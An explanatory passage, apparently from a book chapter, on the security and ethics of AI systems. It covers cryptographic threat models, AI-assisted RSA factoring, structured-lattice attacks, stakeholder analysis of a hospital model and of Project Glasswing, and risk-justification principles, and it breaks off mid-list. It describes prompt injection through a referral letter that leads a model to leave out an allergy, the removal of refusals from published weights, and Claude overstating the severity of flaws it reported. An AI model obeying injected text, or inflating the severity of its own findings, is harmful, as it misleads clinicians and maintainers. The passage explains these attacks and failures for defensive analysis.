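Even an attacker with no skill can succeed by guessing. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% chance of at least one success in three million attempts, which a program sending 100 requests a second can make in a little over eight hours. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. A system with no recorded breaches may also simply not have been attacked yet.

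Attackers also choose where to attack. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists five parties whose misbehaviour can corrupt an AI system: the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, whoever wrote the documents that users give it, and the outside systems it consults. Strong passwords for hospital staff don't stop someone from corrupting the hospital's AI system through a referral letter. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Without one, nobody can check a claim that a system is secure.

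### Perfect secrecy and its conditions

The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in a 1949 paper that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure against an attacker with unlimited time and computing power. Suppose a hospital wants to send a pharmacy the dose 5, and the two share a secret random digit, say 8. The hospital adds 8 to the dose to get 13 and sends only the last digit, 3. Because 3 is less than 8, the pharmacy subtracts 8 from 13 and recovers the 5.

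An eavesdropper sees the 3. The dose could be 0 if the secret digit was 3, or 1 if it was 2, and so on through all ten possibilities. Exactly one secret digit fits each dose, and all the digits were equally likely, so the 3 gives no reason to favour any dose over another. Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy puts this as an equation, in which *M* is the message and *C* is what the eavesdropper sees:

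P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*)

The probability of each message is the same after seeing the encrypted text as before, so a faster computer is no help.

The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never used twice. Shannon showed that the key must be this long, because with fewer possible keys than messages an eavesdropper could try every key and rule some messages out. Reusing a key also breaks the secrecy, because subtracting one encrypted text from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had issued duplicate pages of key.

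Perfect secrecy doesn't stop tampering either. Someone who changes the encrypted 3 to a 4 on the way to the pharmacy changes the dose from 5 to 6, without knowing either dose. To detect the change, the hospital also needs a check based on a secret key, like the one Lin and colleagues describe for messages in general.

None of this protects a model from the text it reads. The pad keeps a message from people who shouldn't read it, but the hospital's model has to read the referral letter, and the attacker may have written it. The pad works because the encrypted text is statistically independent of the message. A similar guarantee for the model would make its output independent of the letter, so an attacker couldn't use the letter to change the output, but the model couldn't summarise the letter either. The hospital wants the letter to influence the model in some ways, such as by reporting that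 a patient's kidneys are failing, but not in others. Which influences are acceptable depends on what the letter means, and Shannon's proof doesn't cover meaning.

### Security as a cost to the attacker

One-time pads are too cumbersome for most purposes, so nearly all encryption relies on problems that can be solved in principle but take too much computation. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's encrypted messages. Engineers measure the work this takes in bits of security, where each additional bit doubles it. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits of security, or roughly 19 billion trillion (2^74) steps.

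The effort needed to factor a large number can fall quickly. The 829-bit challenge number RSA-250 held the public record from 2020. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core) and tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260, which he found with the help of graphics processors and AI agents (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

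Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them. AI therefore made an old method cheaper to apply by doing engineering work that used to need scarce specialists. Weis is an expert, so the case doesn't show that an amateur could do the same, but defenders should no longer count on that labour being slow and expensive. The same applies to finding flaws in software, where Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage.

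Most RSA keys in use are still far too long to break. They have at least about 2,000 bits, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* By the usual rough formula for the best factoring method on ordinary computers, a 2,048-bit number takes some 35 billion times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years. A 1,024-bit number takes only about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, so Weis's 1,100 GPUs might factor one in ten months if memory didn't become the bottleneck. That estimate predates the finding, reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, of two ways to make such attacks easier. A hospital whose older equipment uses 1,024-bit keys and whose newer equipment uses 2,048-bit keys should replace the older equipment first.

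### The lattice results

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key size. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore issued replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use grids with extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient but that attackers could try to exploit.

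In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that exploits this structure. The company had first shown the results to the US government and to outside cryptographers, who responded as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the significance is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the problem. Let *n* be the size of each structured piece of the grid. If the computation grew as 2^*n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would square it. If it grew as *n*^(log₂ *n*), which is closer to the new algorithm's behaviour, the same doubling would multiply it by only about 130,000.

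These toy formulas leave out the constants, which for now make the attack impractical against the standards. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more pieces while keeping *n* at 256, so the finding about growing *n* doesn't directly apply to the way they scale.

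NIST (2026) assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. Still, CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, and Anthropic itself wrote that the findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". This lower confidence need not change the advice because, as CIRG points out, organisations that delay the change will keep relying on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

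A second warning that week was harder to act on because it didn't name the affected systems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the agencies for not naming the systems. Secrecy may give defenders time, but a hospital can't tell whether its own equipment is affected. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

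Part of the reason for haste is that data encrypted today may be decrypted later. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. If a patient's genetic data must stay private for 50 years, a hospital that sends them today needs encryption that nobody who copies them can break before 2076. Governments now set deadlines for replacing vulnerable methods. An American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and requires the whole transition to be complete by 2035.

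### Defending language models

Cryptographers can estimate the effort needed to break a system, even if they dispute the figures, but nobody can yet do the same for misleading a language model. The central problem is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it should only process, such as a letter, as an instruction.

Database software had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by making the software handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore considers it "very possible" that developers will never fully eliminate the problem. David C advises treating it as a permanent residual risk, distrusting any product said to "stop" it, and reconsidering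 whether to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Rescorla also finds no known robust defence, and sees reasons to think one may be infeasible with current designs. Both judgements are about today's technology, and a different architecture could change them.

*The Defense Trilemma* tries to turn part of this into a theorem. In it, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They assume that every prompt has a danger score and that prompts with scores below a threshold are safe. They prove that no such defence can have all three of these properties:

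- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which means that it leaves safe prompts alone.
- It is complete, so that everything the model receives after rewriting scores below the threshold.

The proof uses a series of safe prompts that approach a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, and therefore not below it. The defence leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged. Such a series always exists if the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

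This first result is mild, since a developer could set the threshold a little lower and tolerate prompts that sit on it. A second, stronger theorem shows that if danger rises steeply enough near the boundary compared with how fast the defence can reduce it, a whole region of prompts stays strictly unsafe. A proof-checking program has verified the theorems, so the remaining doubt is whether their assumptions fit real systems. Real prompts are strings of separate symbols, so the assumption of continuity is an idealisation. A version for finite sets of prompts shows only that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which a system does deliberately when it answers every dangerous request with the same refusal.

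Bhatt and colleagues list defences that their theorems don't cover, including safety training, changes to the model's design, output filters, human review, and systems that reject a prompt outright. The theorems therefore rule out only a perfect, smooth rewriter of prompts. Like the undecidability results for programs, they don't show that every particular system is insecure. They also don't show that the other defences are enough.

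The strongest defences work outside the model. The hospital's dose filter blocks any dose above the table's maximum even when an attacker has misled the model, provided the attacker can't alter the filter or the table. Permissions also work from outside, and David C endorses the rule that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges while it reads. A model reading letters from the public then can't change prescriptions, because members of the public can't. Rescorla goes further and advises designers to plan as if the model itself were malicious. But restricting what a model can do doesn't protect what it writes. If a letter leads the model to leave an allergy out of its summary, the model hasn't exceeded its permissions, and a doctor may still act on the summary.

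### Why releasing a model is irreversible

When a company hosts a model on its own computers, it can respond to a newly discovered attack by adding a filter, retraining the model or withdrawing it. It gives up all three options when it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can copy the file and run it without the company's filters. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which Rescorla calls relatively straightforward with current models. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help, because people who want the old one can keep it.

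A decision to publish a model's weights therefore has to hold up against future attackers. Rescorla notes that techniques for removing safeguards improve, so a model that seemed safe at release may later become unsafe. Even the best tests at release can't rule this out. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a company that keeps its weights private must also protect them from intruders.

There are good reasons to publish weights. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers and never send patient records to a supplier. Rescorla also argues that capable open models are already so widely available that restricting new ones wouldn't stop determined criminals. This argument is persuasive for a model no more capable than those already public. It is much weaker for the first model with a particular dangerous ability, because criminals have no earlier open model to use instead.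 A developer that is unsure can wait and publish next year, though some people would have to do without the model until then. Once it has published the weights, it can't reverse the decision.

### What a security decision should include

The hospital board can't honestly approve its system as "secure", but it could approve it as secure enough against outsiders who can send letters and spend a few thousand pounds, while recording that it has not defended the system against a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest pharmacist. Somebody can test this narrower claim, and if the hospital later starts treating politicians, the board will know that it needs a new claim.

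The approval also needs an expiry date. A year may be reasonable for the model, with an earlier review if the supplier changes it, the hospital connects it to new tools or someone publishes a relevant attack. Approval of the encryption can last longer, depending on the official deadlines and how long the records must stay private. CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace an encryption scheme quickly. This costs less if the hospital asks for it before buying the equipment.

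Several layers of defense help only if they fail in different ways, and this matters even more against attackers than against accidents. An attacker will look for an input that gets past every layer, and an input that defeats one filter may also defeat a similar one. For checking drug doses, a fixed dose table and a pharmacist are a better pair than two language models. For the same reason, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine encryption schemes built on different mathematics.

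The board should then assume that every layer of defense has failed and ask how much damage could follow. A successful attack exposes one record if the model can open only the record of the patient being discharged, but it might expose 200,000 if the model can search the whole archive. Limiting how many requests one sender can make, and raising an alarm after repeated failures, also stops an attacker from guessing repeatedly with little effort.

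Finally, the hospital needs a recovery plan that its staff have rehearsed. They should know who can switch the model off at night and how to write discharge instructions without it. They can restore altered prescriptions from a backup and replace stolen keys, but they can't recall patient records that someone has copied. Nearly all the protection for those records has to come beforehand, from giving the model access to only the ones its work requires.

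## Listing who benefits, who is exposed and who decides

If an intruder copies the hospital's records, the patients suffer most of the harm, although the board chose the AI system and the hospital saved the doctors' time. A risk figure such as one fatal overdose per 200,000 discharges doesn't show whether the people who might die wanted the system, gained from it or had never heard of it. The board therefore needs a list of who gains, who could be harmed and who has a say before it chooses a criterion.

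### Three roles and seven questions

A common starting point is the three-party model, which the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed in 2007 and illustrated with railway cases. Almost every decision about risk involves people who are exposed to it, people who benefit from it and people who decide. One person can hold several of these roles. "Benefit" includes saving money, so a hospital that avoids the expense of a second pharmacist benefits from the risk that the pharmacist would have removed.

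Hermansson and Hansson compared the roles in pairs and arrived at seven questions, paraphrased here with the hospital in mind:

1. **How much do the exposed people gain from the risk?** Some patients get home sooner because of the model, while others would have left at the same hour anyway.
2. **Is the division of risks and benefits fair?** A good total can hide the fact that the same people carry every new risk.
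3. **Could sharing the gains differently, or paying compensation, make it less unfair?** If so, the board can improve the arrangement without abandoning the system.
4. **How far do the exposed people decide for themselves?** A patient who can ask for a doctor's instructions instead has some control.
5. **Do they have all the relevant information?** Patients who don't know that a model drafted their instructions have less reason to double-check the dose.
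6. **Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?** Somebody has to speak for unconscious patients and small children.
7. **Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?** This exposes a conflict of interest.

*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies the same questions to nuclear power and explains that they deal with matters that probabilities describe badly or not at all. For example, economists can price some of what the exposed people gain, but not all of it. The board can therefore start answering the questions before it has a reliable overdose rate. The drawback is that the answers may be the same whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

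For this reason Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends using an ethical risk analysis alongside the ordinary kind. In the first of its three steps, the analyst identifies the people concerned and gives each of them one or more of the three roles. The second step is a finer classification that identifies ethically problematic combinations of roles. In the third, the analyst weighs risks against benefits for each individual, then examines how they are distributed, whose rights are at stake and who has power over whom. This step also covers people with supporting roles, such as experts and journalists, since a consultant who understates the overdose rate, for example, can sway the board's decision without having a vote.

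### The seven combinations

Each person either holds or lacks each of the three roles, which gives eight combinations. Excluding people who hold none leaves seven.

| Roles held | Example at the hospital | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed only | A former patient whose old records helped train the model, which might leak them | Why this person should bear the risk at all |
| Benefits only | An insurer that pays for shorter stays | Whether it presses the hospital to take more risk |
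| Decides only | A regulator that can ban the software | Whether it knows enough about either side |
| Exposed and benefits | A patient who gets home sooner | Whether the patient could have refused |
| Exposed and decides | A volunteer who tries an early version on their own prescriptions, for the sake of later patients | Whether the volunteer understands the risk and is free of pressure |
| Benefits and decides | A board that meets its budget because the model saves doctors' time | Whether anyone can overrule it |
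| All three | A doctor who uses the model to draft instructions for their own pills | Whether anyone else is exposed too |

The people to worry about most are those who are exposed to a risk but neither benefit from it nor can refuse it. We can't forbid every such risk, because even driving down a street imposes one on the residents. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky biological experiments, quotes Hansson's answer that everyone has a right not to be exposed unless the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. The risk from driving mostly meets this condition, since residents also travel and receive deliveries, but the former patient's exposure may not.

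The combination of benefiting and deciding is also troubling, because the board sees the savings in its accounts every month while the overdoses happen to other people. Even an honest board will therefore tend to accept more risk than it would if its own members took the pills. The two troubling combinations tend to occur together, because a board that gains from a risk it doesn't share has usually placed that risk on someone else.

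Still, a troubling combination of these roles isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead. A speeding ambulance endangers pedestrians who had no say in its route and gain nothing from the trip, but hardly anyone would ban ambulances. A combination can also look harmless when it isn't. A regulator appears only to decide, but its staff also stand to benefit if they hope to work for the supplier one day.

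### Dependence and domination

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, apply the three roles to AI systems. They are mainly interested in the relationships between people, for which they borrow five types from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. The five types are all the ways to divide three roles among separate parties:

- In **individualism**, one party holds all three roles.
- In a **paternalist** relationship, one party decides, and another both benefits and is exposed.
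- In a **guarantor** relationship, one party decides and is exposed while another benefits. Douglas and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose AI-generated work turns out to infringe copyright.
- In a **negative externality**, one party decides and benefits while another is exposed.
- In an **adjudicatory** relationship, three different parties hold the three roles.

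In every type except individualism, somebody depends on a decision that somebody else makes.

Douglas and colleagues' main example is an AI system that designs surgical tools. It uses scans of a patient to design a surgical robot attachment for one operation on that patient. A fabricator then 3D-prints the attachment. The developer decides how the system works and what shapes it may produce, while the surgeon and patient benefit from a better tool and suffer if it fails. Douglas and colleagues therefore call the developer's relationship with the surgeon and patient paternalist. They class its relationship with the fabricator, who may receive a flawed design, as a negative externality.

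These labels are a little too simple. The developer presumably sells the system, so it both decides on the patient's exposure and gains from it. The fabricator presumably gets paid. The surgeon decides whether to use the tool and can inspect it first. Taking these facts into account would change the labels, so they are best treated as a first draft.

The idea of domination is more useful because it focuses on what the weaker party can do. In republican political theory, one person dominates another by holding arbitrary power over them, even if the powerful person never abuses it. A surgeon who could choose any tool for any reason, without having to explain the choice, would dominate the patient even if every choice were excellent. Douglas and colleagues use a test for risk from Maheshwari and Nyholm, in which a decision-maker dominates the people exposed to a risk if they depend on the decision-maker,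 have less power, and can't limit or control the risk imposed on them. For instance, passengers choose to enter a driverless taxi, but other road users can't choose whether to be exposed to the risk it creates.

The power is not arbitrary if effective rules known to both sides limit it, or if the exposed people have asked the decision-maker to act for them and can hold that person to account. In the surgical case, Douglas and colleagues argue that the developer's obligations to reduce the risks and answer for the designs keep dependence from becoming domination.

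That seems right only where somebody can enforce the obligations. In the surgical case, the surgeon can reject a tool, the hospital can drop the system, the surgical college can restrict its use and the regulator can ban it. Without them, nobody outside the developer could limit its power, and the patient would have to rely on the developer's conscience. A list of groups should therefore record who can refuse, as well as who gains and who is exposed.

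### An AI that finds software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which its models search software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Much of the software is open source, meaning anyone may read and use the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. A report from the AI protects users only after a maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it, and the users install it.

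The harm to consider is an attack through a flaw that has been found but not yet fixed. The work of handling reports of such flaws also belongs on the list.

| Group | Role | Gain | Exposure | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Decides and benefits | Reputation, and evidence of what its models can do | Embarrassment if reports are wrong or details leak | Can check more, report less or stop |
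| Companies that build products on open-source code | Benefit, are exposed, and decide when to update | Flaws found at no charge | Attacks on their products, and the cost of updating | Can't stop the search, but can pay for fixes or replace a component |
| Volunteer maintainers | Exposed, with some benefit; decide about fixes | Free scans, and grants for some | Long hours, burnout, and blame if an attack succeeds | Can ignore reports, but can't stop anyone from searching public code |
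| Users of unpatched software | Exposed; benefit once they have the fix | Safer software later | Theft of data and loss of services | Almost none, since many don't know they rely on the software |
| Attackers | Benefit, and decide whether to attack | Clues from reports and published fixes | Arrest, occasionally | Nobody makes them take part |

The list includes attackers because the decision affects what they can do. Their gain doesn't count in favour of the project, so the "gain" column can't simply be added up.

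*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, critically reviews the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws. As of November 2, the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 were still waiting to be reported. About 22 flaws had therefore been reported but not marked fixed for each one marked fixed.

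VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with the project's 37,966 findings and sees "a staggering failure". This comparison is unfair because most of the findings are candidates that no outside expert has checked. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws on its dashboard, or about one in eight. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compares the two counts, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by Anthropic's count, users are still waiting for fixes for most of the reported flaws, although some of those flaws may not be real.

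Many of the reports may not describe real vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without the check by an outside firm that the others received. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. VulnCheck reports that they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Claude also overstates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

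Someone has to check which reported flaws are real. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess and that few come with a fix. At four hours each, 4,866 reports would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Anthropic has offered some help in return, including $35 million in credits for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the credits will partly fund fixes.

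The developer could do more of the sorting itself. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But checking takes time, and Anthropic says it already has confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported for lack of capacity. While a real flaw goes unreported, the software's users stay exposed and its maintainer can't help them. The developer has to choose between two exposed groups with opposing interests, because sending everything at once overloads maintainers, and sending only checked reports leaves some users unprotected for longer.

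It is harder to judge whether the developer dominates the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes its new scanning service as voluntary and free, and some maintainers asked for unchecked findings in bulk. Anthropic also follows a published disclosure policy, but a policy that a company writes for itself only weakly limits its power. Maintainers have some power too. KIberblick reports that since October 26 curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. That saves its maintainers work, but it may reveal minor flaws to attackers before users have a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can already turn such public clues into working attacks.

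Users are in the weakest position, since both the developer and the maintainers can shift risk onto them. So far the damage appears small. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if the project had succeeded and maintainers had fixed the flaws in time.

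### How lists go wrong

Most lists start with a system's users, so they miss people who never use it directly. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) links a week in October 2026 when many websites went down to PHP, software that runs nearly 70% of all sites. Few of the people who couldn't reach a site that week had chosen PHP or heard of it.

Mapping the process in which people use the AI helps, but it has the same bias. For the surgical tools, this method produced eight groups: designers, fabricators, hospitals, patients, radiologists, regulators, surgeons and surgical colleges. The list leaves out the workers who label training data. Douglas and colleagues include them in a separate list of general classes, along with the people whose personal data a model learned from. They also want analysts to count the hardware as part of the system so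 that they don't overlook its environmental impact. Counting the hardware adds people who live near a data centre and may be affected by its noise and its demand for water and power.

Children and future people are easy to miss because they don't answer surveys or attend meetings. For example, the hospital's genetic data also reveal something about patients' children and grandchildren, so a leak this year could harm people born in 2050. The board can't consult those people, but it can appoint someone to argue for them.

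As a practical remedy, the board can follow the system through its whole life, asking who supplied the data, where the computers are, who receives the output, who lives with those people, and what remains after someone switches the system off. It should then show the list to people outside the hospital, who will probably think of more people to add.

A second mistake is to define groups so broadly that differences within them disappear. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, but curl alone received 45. A Linux Foundation survey, covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest, and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. "Users" is just as broad a group, because a bank with a security team may install a fix within hours,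 while a small clinic's scanner may never get one. It makes sense to split a group whenever differences in its members' gain, exposure or power to refuse would change the decision, but no further.

A different error is to list people under only one role when they hold several. Stenberg's team runs AI tools on curl's code itself, so it benefits from the same technology that fills its inbox and should be listed as both a beneficiary and a victim. Members of the hospital board may also be patients there, and may say in good faith that they run the same risk as everyone else. They do, but they also vote on that risk, and listing them as patients doesn't give the other patients a vote.

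### When everyone seems to hold every role

Listing who benefits, who is exposed and who decides may seem pointless for a general-purpose AI model, because nearly everyone could appear on all three lists. Most people can use one, anybody could be harmed by one, and everyone has some say as a customer and a voter.

The objection works only if we treat the model as a single risk. Suppose a chatbot helps a pensioner find recipes and also helps criminals write convincing fraudulent letters. The pensioner benefits from the chatbot, is exposed to fraud and can cancel the subscription. But cancelling would take away the recipes and leave the risk of fraud unchanged. Controlling one's own use of a system doesn't mean controlling the risk it creates, and the pensioner has practically no say over the risk of fraud.

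The pensioner's recipes may not be a reason to accept the fraud risk either. If the developer could block the fraudulent letters without losing the recipes, the pensioner could have them without the risk. But if the block would also stop the chatbot from helping people write honest letters to their banks, the loss of that help should count as a reason to accept the risk. The list should therefore have an entry for each risk, and count only the benefits that people would lose if the developer removed that risk.

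Some risks reach everybody, such as a catastrophe that could kill anyone on Earth. Even then, people differ greatly in how much they benefit and how much they decide, which a table of ticks would not show. An executive might own $50 million of shares in an AI company, while an office worker saves an hour a week with its model and a farmer has never used it. All three face the same small chance of dying if the model fails. Delaying the release by a month to halve that chance would benefit their safety equally, but the executive might lose a fortune, the office worker would lose about four hours of saved time, and the farmer would lose nothing. Of the three, only the executive can order the delay.

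## Whether benefits to some people can justify risks to others

Even after a list shows that some people bear a risk for others' benefit, someone must decide whether that is acceptable. Economists and philosophers have proposed several principles for deciding, but these principles lead to different conclusions even in a simple case.

Suppose an AI system that controls heating would save each of its million users £50. The company can install it in one of two ways:

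- **Option A** runs the software in the users' own boilers. Each of the million users has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a fault.
- **Option B** runs it in a central plant beside a village of a thousand people, who heat their homes with wood and get none of the savings. Each villager has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from a fault, and the users face no risk.

Each option has one expected death. If faults kill people one at a time and independently, the chance of at least one death is also the same, about 63%. Many people would still think B is worse, because each villager's risk is a thousand times each user's and the villagers get nothing in return. The principles differ on whether either fact matters.

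### Adding up gains and losses

A cost-benefit analyst puts a price on every gain and loss, adds them up regardless of who they fall on, and approves an option if the total is positive. If the analyst prices an expected death at £2 million, each option saves £50 million at a cost of £2 million. The analyst would approve either one and have no reason to prefer A.

Economists often defend this method with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. At £2 million per death, a one-in-a-thousand risk is valued at £2,000 per villager. The users could compensate the whole village by paying £2 each, which would leave every user £48 better off, so B passes. Actually paying the villagers might change the moral position, but the test doesn't require payment, and the villagers gain nothing from the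 fact that they could have been paid.

The best argument for adding up risks and benefits across people is that it saves lives. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) criticises the method but gives a case where it works well. A region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so about 100 more people will die each year if belts are optional. Adding up is also impartial, because a villager's death counts as much as a user's. People who lose from one decision may gain from the next, so over a lifetime nearly everybody might do better under this method.

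That last point fails if the same people keep losing. A village with cheap land and little political influence may get the heating plant this year and a waste incinerator the next. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh its health risks. The factory's neighbours bear all of those risks but get a much smaller share of the benefits.

Adding up expected deaths also ignores how concentrated a risk is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Adding up favours the first option, because 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. In the heating example, if engineers cut each villager's risk to one in 1,100, B would have 0.91 expected deaths and the analyst would have to recommend it over A. Anyone who still prefers A must think that something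 besides the total matters.

### Extra weight for people who are worse off

An analyst can still add up gains and losses but give more weight to those that fall on people who are badly off. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, includes distributional effects in a proposal's social value, though it counts only value to UK residents. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more firmly encourages officials to use distributional weights where relevant.

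The usual weights rest on the idea that an extra pound matters more to someone who has fewer of them:

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^*η*

Here *η* (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The guidance uses *η* to compare benefits now with benefits in the future, but it can also be used to compare benefits to rich and poor people. With these three values, an extra pound for someone on half the average income gets a weight of 2, 2.5 or 2.8, compared with 1 for someone on the average income.

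These weights matter most when the analyst values a risk by what people would pay to avoid it. If users on average incomes would pay £2,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk, villagers on half that income might pay only £1,000. Without weights, the analyst would value a villager's life at half a user's and recommend B because its victims are poor. A weight of 2 for the villagers makes the two options equal again.

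To make B worse than A, the analyst has to weight well-being itself, which philosophers call prioritarianism. One way is to take the square root of each person's lifetime well-being before adding. Suppose users can expect a score of 100 and villagers 64, and an early death would reduce any of their scores by 20. A user's death then lowers the total by √100 − √80 = 1.06 and a villager's by √64 − √44 = 1.37, so B is about 29% worse.

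This result depends entirely on the villagers being worse off. If they were wealthy retirees with higher scores than the users, the same formula would rank B above A. If both groups scored 100, B would be no worse than A, or about 0.005% worse if the analyst took the square root of each person's expected score instead. Weighting is a good response to disadvantage, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with endangering bystanders.

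### A right not to be put at risk

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, imagines that Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table. Without knowing whether it is loaded, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty and Jones is unharmed, but Smith still shouldn't have done it. Steigleder concludes that a right not to be harmed implies a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason.

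This fits the common reaction to B better than any way of adding up benefits and risks does. The company has to justify the risk to each villager separately, and saving strangers £50 each doesn't seem to justify it, however many strangers there are.

It is hard to say where the right stops. Robert Nozick, whom Hansson quotes, asked how slight a probability of harm still violates someone's rights. If any probability does, the villagers would need the consent of all their neighbours even to light their wood fires, because the smoke slightly raises the neighbours' risk of disease. A cut-off at some low probability would solve the practical problem, but Nozick saw that there is no basis in rights for choosing one. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights although the loss is tiny, so it is unclear why a tiny chance of a large loss should be exempt.

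Steigleder bases the limit on the rights of the person who acts. Banning every risk would restrict that person's freedom too much, so people may generally take some risks without special permission. These include risks of minor or fully repairable damage, and risks of death to individuals if the person acting can control them well enough to be sufficiently sure that nobody will be harmed, as in careful driving. Any other serious risk needs a special justification, such as the agreement of the people exposed.

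This criterion is harder to meet for a product with many users. A careful driver can be almost certain of not killing anyone on a given trip. The company in option A exposes a million people at once to a tiny risk each, so it has a 63% chance of killing at least one of them. Both options therefore need a special justification. Users could provide one for A by agreeing to the risk, but nobody has asked the villagers in option B whether they agree.

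### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from the same right but bases the exceptions on what exposed people get in return. The requirement of an equitable system of risk-taking, mentioned earlier, dates from 2003, and the 2004 paper builds up to it through five rules, each of which corrects the one before:

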